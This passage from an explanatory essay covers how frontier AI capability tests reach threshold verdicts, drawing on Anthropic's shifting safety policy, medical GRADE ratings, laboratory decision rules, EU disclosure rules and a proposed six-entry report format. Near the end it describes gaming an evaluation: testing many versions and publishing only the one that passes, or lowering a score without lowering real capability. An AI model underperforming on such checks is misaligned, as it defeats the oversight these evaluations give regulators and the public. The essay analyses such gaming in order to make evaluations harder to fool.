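According to WDBO, Anthropic has since described Opus 4 and other models from 2025 as "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That doesn't settle whether Opus 4 could have significantly helped novices, the question that led to the precaution.

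### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, it described this experience as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have helped, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

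Anthropic planned to add safeguards when a model crossed one of its thresholds, and to use the evidence to urge other developers and governments to act. It activated the safeguards without waiting for proof, but the effort to get others to act mostly didn't work, because Anthropic's own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action.

Depending on what "±" means, there was a 29 to 43% chance that Opus 4's uplift exceeded 2.8, which is more than enough to justify affordable safeguards. The chance that it exceeded 5, the level Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, was at most 11% and probably below 1%. Someone who wants to impose costs on other companies needs stronger evidence, much as police do to issue a speeding ticket.

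Acting as if a threshold had been crossed also stops working when the next set of safeguards can't yet be achieved. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible." A developer that must adopt such security whenever it can't rule out a capability may have to stop work because of an unresolved test. Anthropic changed its rule by separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and by replacing some hard commitments with public goals. It argued that making the higher levels easy to comply with instead would have undermined the policy's purpose.

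Anthropic was open about the problem, but the change also removed pressure on the company just as the old rule was about to become burdensome. A default that puts the burden of proof on the developer protects the public only if the developer follows it when proof is hard to get.

Verdicts since then have relied more on judgment. Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating research, but SmarterX reports that the model reached a 427-fold speed-up on one programming test, well past the 300-fold mark that represented 40 hours of human work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found that the company's report did not adequately support it, though the risk could still be low.

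Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's evaluations, Anthropic focused less on whether the model was above or below a threshold and more on the overall risk. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but this conclusion required judgment because the model had reached the top of many tests.

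Anthropic did reach a verdict on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, concluding after automated tests and tests with human participants that it was below a higher biology threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, describes a model at this threshold as one that would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialized expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. A developer can therefore still clear a model when the relevant threshold is further away, though doing so now takes more expensive tests.

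Better definitions would reduce some of the ambiguity. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had replaced simple threshold statements with more detailed ones. In biology, missing data are a bigger obstacle. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but say that for biology they lack expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Without those estimates, nobody can say with much confidence whether an uplift of 2.8 is an acceptable limit.

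Taking precautions can also weaken a developer's reason to find out whether a model crosses the threshold. Once Anthropic had paid for Level 3 safeguards and expected every later flagship model to need them, a definitive trial of Opus 4 could save it little. Governments and other developers would have gained much more from the result, because they still had to decide whether to require or adopt similar safeguards. They therefore have good reason to share the cost of such trials and to start recruiting participants before a model reaches the safety margin.

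## What a single score hides and what a report should state

Suppose two evaluation reports each give a model's score as 42%. The first score comes from a test equivalent to 40 independent trials, and the threshold is 80%. The second comes from 400 trials, and the threshold is 45%. The standard error is 7.8 points in the first test and 2.5 in the second, so the second is about three times as precise. But only the first test is precise enough to show that the model is below the threshold. Its score is 4.9 standard errors below 80%, and a model at 80% would score 42% or lower less than once in a million tests. The second score is only 1.2 standard errors below 45%, and a model at 45% would score 42% or lower about one time in eight.

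The first verdict would also hold even if the test systematically understated the model's capability by 27 points, because the model would still be clearly below 80%. Sampling error alone leaves the second verdict unresolved, so that test has no margin for bias. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the 42% score alone, and if they see only the standard errors, they will probably trust the wrong report.

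### Verdicts in medicine, laboratories and exams

Medical researchers widely use a system called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence about a treatment is. GRADE used to define certainty partly as confidence that an estimate is correct. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, redefined it as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range. They describe a patient who would take a blood thinner only if it cut the risk of a stroke by at least two percentage points. This patient would make the same decision whether the true reduction was 2.1 points or three.

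Under this definition, the same evidence can be strong enough for one decision and too weak for another. The drug ticagrelor may prevent one death a year among a hundred typical patients who have had a heart attack. A rich country might pay for an even smaller benefit, so its officials can be highly certain that the drug is worth buying. A poor country might need a benefit ten times as large, and its officials could be highly certain that the drug's benefit is too small.

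*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a procedure. Reviewers first choose a threshold, such as the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Reviewers lower it one level if the 95% interval crosses the threshold, and usually two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They can also lower it for other problems, including bias. The final rating determines how they word the conclusion: a treatment "has" an important benefit at high certainty, "likely has" one at moderate certainty, and "may have" one at low certainty.

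In one example, steroids prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from six to 52. The rating stays high if the threshold is five deaths, because the whole interval lies above it, but drops to moderate if the threshold is ten, which falls inside the interval. These ratings make the two cases look more different than they are. Assuming a bell curve and no other information, the chance that the true benefit exceeds the threshold is about 98% for five deaths and about 95% for ten. It is therefore better to publish the interval along with the rating.

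Guyatt and colleagues are also wary of some results far from the threshold. Very large benefits are unusual in randomized trials, and attempts to replicate them often fail. So if a trial with few patients finds a very large benefit, reviewers should consider lowering the rating even though the interval is far from the threshold. AI testers could adopt the same rule. If a new model scores 40 points below a threshold and its predecessor scored 10 points below, a broken test is a more likely explanation than a much weaker model.

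Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues (2025), in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, kept the threshold definition but dropped a set of labels that had confused users, so reviewers now name the threshold or range they chose. For example, *Efficacy and safety of botulinum toxin type a for upper-limb essential tremor* uses thresholds of 5 kg for grip strength and five percentage points for muscle weakness, and states that these are the reviewers' own choices, not validated standards.

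Testing laboratories have stricter rules. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, requires a laboratory to agree on a decision rule with the customer before declaring that an item passes or fails. The rule must specify how measurement uncertainty affects the verdict. If the customer asks the laboratory to ignore uncertainty, it can't issue an accredited verdict, because without any account of uncertainty "the conformity decision is worthless." The laboratory also can't rely on a claim that the test method already accounts for uncertainty, unless the method specifies how.

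A report should state its decision rule because the verdict can depend on it. The diode from the previous section has a 92% chance of being within its limit. If the rule is to accept items with at least a 95% chance and reject those with 90% or less, the laboratory reports the diode as "undetermined", along with the 92%. If the rule is to accept at 95% or more and reject everything else, the diode fails. Under simple acceptance with a cap on the uncertainty, it may pass. When a customer doesn't ask for a verdict, the laboratory reports only the measurement, and the customer decides what to do with it.

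Exam boards often report classification accuracy, which is the estimated share of candidates whom the exam puts on the correct side of the pass mark. This is useful for judging an exam, but much less useful for judging one candidate's result. Suppose a hundred candidates sit an exam with a standard error of five points. Ninety of them are ten points from the pass mark, and the exam classifies about 98% of these correctly. The other ten are 2.5 points away, and only about 69% of these are classified correctly. The overall accuracy is 95%, which greatly overstates the accuracy for candidates near the mark. Similarly, a test's record of usually being right about other models doesn't justify a developer calling a borderline verdict "95% reliable".

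*Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (Kruschke, 2018) proposes a statistical decision rule with three outcomes. The researcher sets a band of values that are equivalent in practice to the value at its center, then finds the range that contains the most plausible 95% of values. The researcher rejects the central value if this range lies entirely outside the band, accepts it if the range lies entirely inside, and withholds judgment if the range overlaps an edge.

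The band is much like an indifference zone, and it lets AI testers distinguish a model that is close to the threshold from one whose score is too imprecise to place. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the zone runs from 45% to 55%. One model's interval is 47% to 53%, and another's is 30% to 70%. Both intervals cross the threshold, so the threshold alone leaves both results unresolved. The first model is almost certainly in the zone, so more testing would achieve little, but the second could be far above or far below it. Zeng, Hultcrantz and Tovey (2025) discuss a similar difficulty in GRADE, where even a narrow interval around "no effect" can cross the threshold. In that case, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference.

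### Six entries for an AI report

An AI tester can combine these practices in a short summary at the front of a report. The table shows an example summary for an invented model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold and consequence | Solving 50% of a fixed pool of network-intrusion tasks. At or above this level, the developer must restrict the model to vetted users. |
| Estimate and interval | 24% (48 of 200 tasks, one attempt each), with a 95% interval from 18% to 30% |
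| Likely biases | A weak scaffold could make the score up to 8 points too low, and six faulty tasks up to 3 points too low. Leaked answers could make it too high. |
| Smallest error that would flip the verdict | An understatement of 20 points, equivalent to 40 tasks wrongly scored as failures |
| Verdict | Below, with at most a 5% risk of false clearance |
| End of validity | After four months, or earlier if further training, new tools or better prompting raise the score above 33% |

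A report should state the threshold first because the other entries depend on it. In 2024, 16 companies signed commitments in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues quote the requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold such as "significant help to attackers" doesn't meet this requirement until someone translates it into a possible test result. The tester should also name the consequence, because readers told only that a model is "below 50%" can't judge how bad a mistake would be.

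The 20 points come from the condition for absorbing bias. The model scored 26 points below the threshold, and sampling error accounts for about six of those points at a 5% risk, which leaves about 20. The listed biases could together make the score 11 points too low, about nine fewer than it would take to flip the verdict from "below" to "unresolved". Leaked answers would make the score too high, so correcting for them would not flip the verdict.

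Readers can use this figure to check a criticism themselves. If an outsider finds another dozen faulty tasks that the model failed, the correction is at most six points. Together with the 11 points already listed, that makes at most 17, so the verdict holds. Scoring errors alone would overturn the verdict only if the tester had misjudged more than a quarter of the model's 152 failures, which a reviewer could check by reading a random sample of them.

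A laboratory might also report the probability that the model is below the threshold. This is a good idea for a borderline result, but the figure would be misleading for this model. Counting only sampling error, the chance that a model at the threshold would score 24% is less than one in a trillion. The test doesn't justify that much confidence, because it might understate capability by 11 points, and perhaps by more for reasons the tester has missed.

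The tester calculates the date in the last entry by assuming that better prompting and tools add two points a month to the score. At that rate, the nine spare points run out in about four and a half months, which the tester rounds down.

### What regulators and the public see

The EU's Code of Practice already requires some of these entries. Measure 7.2 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to give details of the safety margin and to state when the argument for safety would no longer hold. These requirements roughly match the entries for the verdict and the end of its validity. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

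Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how testers scored the tasks and elicited the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human ones where that applies. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test is like, but not to find most of its faults. If something went wrong in 10% of the runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples would show it.

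Neither measure explicitly requires a confidence interval or the smallest error that would change the verdict. A developer could describe a ten-point margin in detail and leave officials to work out whether ten points is enough for the test. The AI Office could fix this without changing the code by asking for the calculation whenever a developer relies on a margin.

Officials may also see the justification before the evidence. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it supplies an interim version immediately. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the evaluation results. This delay does little harm when a model is far below every threshold, but officials can't judge the reasons for proceeding with a borderline model without the results.

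The public gets much less information than the AI Office, which sees the report without redactions except where national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the margin, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information. Even so, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice.

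Voluntary reports cover different entries. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to covering all six, because METR gave an interval, reanalyzed its data under different assumptions and compared the results with a level it considered too low to be dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gave limits for the planning trial before the verdict, but did not define its "±".

In November 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below its AI research threshold but said it was uncertain. Admitting the uncertainty is better than hiding it, but "uncertain" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong, and these call for different precautions. The UK AI Security Institute's December report on its hardest simulated network covers the estimate and the likely bias, but the threshold is unclear because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" is vague.

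### Readers with other thresholds

Some readers will have a different question from the one a verdict answers. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis* notes that any decision to accept or reject a value reduces everything the researcher has learned to "a single bit of information." If researchers also publish the interval, readers can apply their own bands.

The developer cleared the invented model against a threshold of 50%, but suppose a government thinks the danger begins at 35%. The score is only 11 points below that level. Sampling error takes up about half of that distance, and the rest is smaller than the possible bias of 11 points, so the result is unresolved for the government. An official could work this out quickly from the full summary, but not from "below threshold" alone.

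Forecasters are worse off because they may need more precision than the verdict requires. Suppose a developer releases three models at six-month intervals and tests each on 100 new tasks, with a threshold of 50%. The models score 14%, 26% and 38%. All three verdicts are "below", and all are justified if the test is unbiased. But if only the verdicts are published, readers can't see that the next model may reach the threshold.

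The scores show the trend only roughly. The gain over the year is 24 points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 36. Ignoring the uncertainty in the latest score, the developer's models would gain the remaining 12 points in four months at the fastest of these rates and in a year at the slowest. So a test can be precise enough for today's decision but too rough for planning the next one. The developer could narrow the forecast by reusing some of the same tasks for every model, as long as the answers haven't leaked. Outsiders could narrow it by combining results from several developers, but only if the developers publish their data.

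A developer who publishes a distance in points can also mislead readers by choosing the scale that makes the gap look wider. In the earlier example, a model that gets through each stage of a ten-stage attack 90% of the time completes the whole attack 35% of the time. If the threshold is 50% for the whole attack, the model is 15 points below it. The same threshold is 93.3% per stage, which puts the model only about three points below it.

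Expressing the distance in standard errors removes most of the discrepancy between the two scales. If the standard error is two points per stage, it is nearly eight points for the whole attack, so the model is about 1.7 standard errors below the threshold on the stage scale and 2.0 on the attack scale. Some difference remains because the conversion between the scales isn't linear. The range of most plausible values in Kruschke's rule also depends on the scale, so changing the scale could change a borderline verdict. *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticizes the rule as it stands but argues that it can be repaired. The probability that the model has reached the threshold doesn't depend on the scale, because a stage rate above 93.3% and an attack rate above 50% are the same event.

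Developers have even more freedom in choosing what to measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well. The paper argues that choosing a metric always involves judging which errors matter most, and that developers should document that judgment and report separate metrics instead of one combined figure. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems, such as medical ones, to justify their metrics.

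For a capability test, the most useful safeguard is to state what a model at the threshold would score on the same tasks. If the tasks are three logits too hard, a model exactly at the threshold would score about 5%, so a score of 5% would not show that the tested model is below the threshold. The tester should set this reference score, the metric and the decision rule before testing the model.

A developer can also aim just below a published threshold. This is fair if the model's true capability stays below the threshold, and anyone who objects to the result should argue for a lower one. It is a problem if only the score stays below. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, all exactly at the threshold, and gives each a separate test with a 5% risk of false clearance. There is a 23% chance that at least one version passes, and the developer could then publish only that result. Reports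 should therefore state how many versions the developer tested and how often. Keeping some tasks secret from the people who train the model would also make it harder to lower the score without lowering the capability.

The need for secrecy limits how much data testers can release, because published tasks can end up in training data and transcripts from a biological weapons test might help an attacker. But a developer can publish whether the model solved each task on each attempt, with a rough rating of the task's difficulty. Readers can use these results to calculate the standard error, allow for repeated attempts and see whether the verdict depends on a few unusual tasks. The developer can also show the tasks to a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence.
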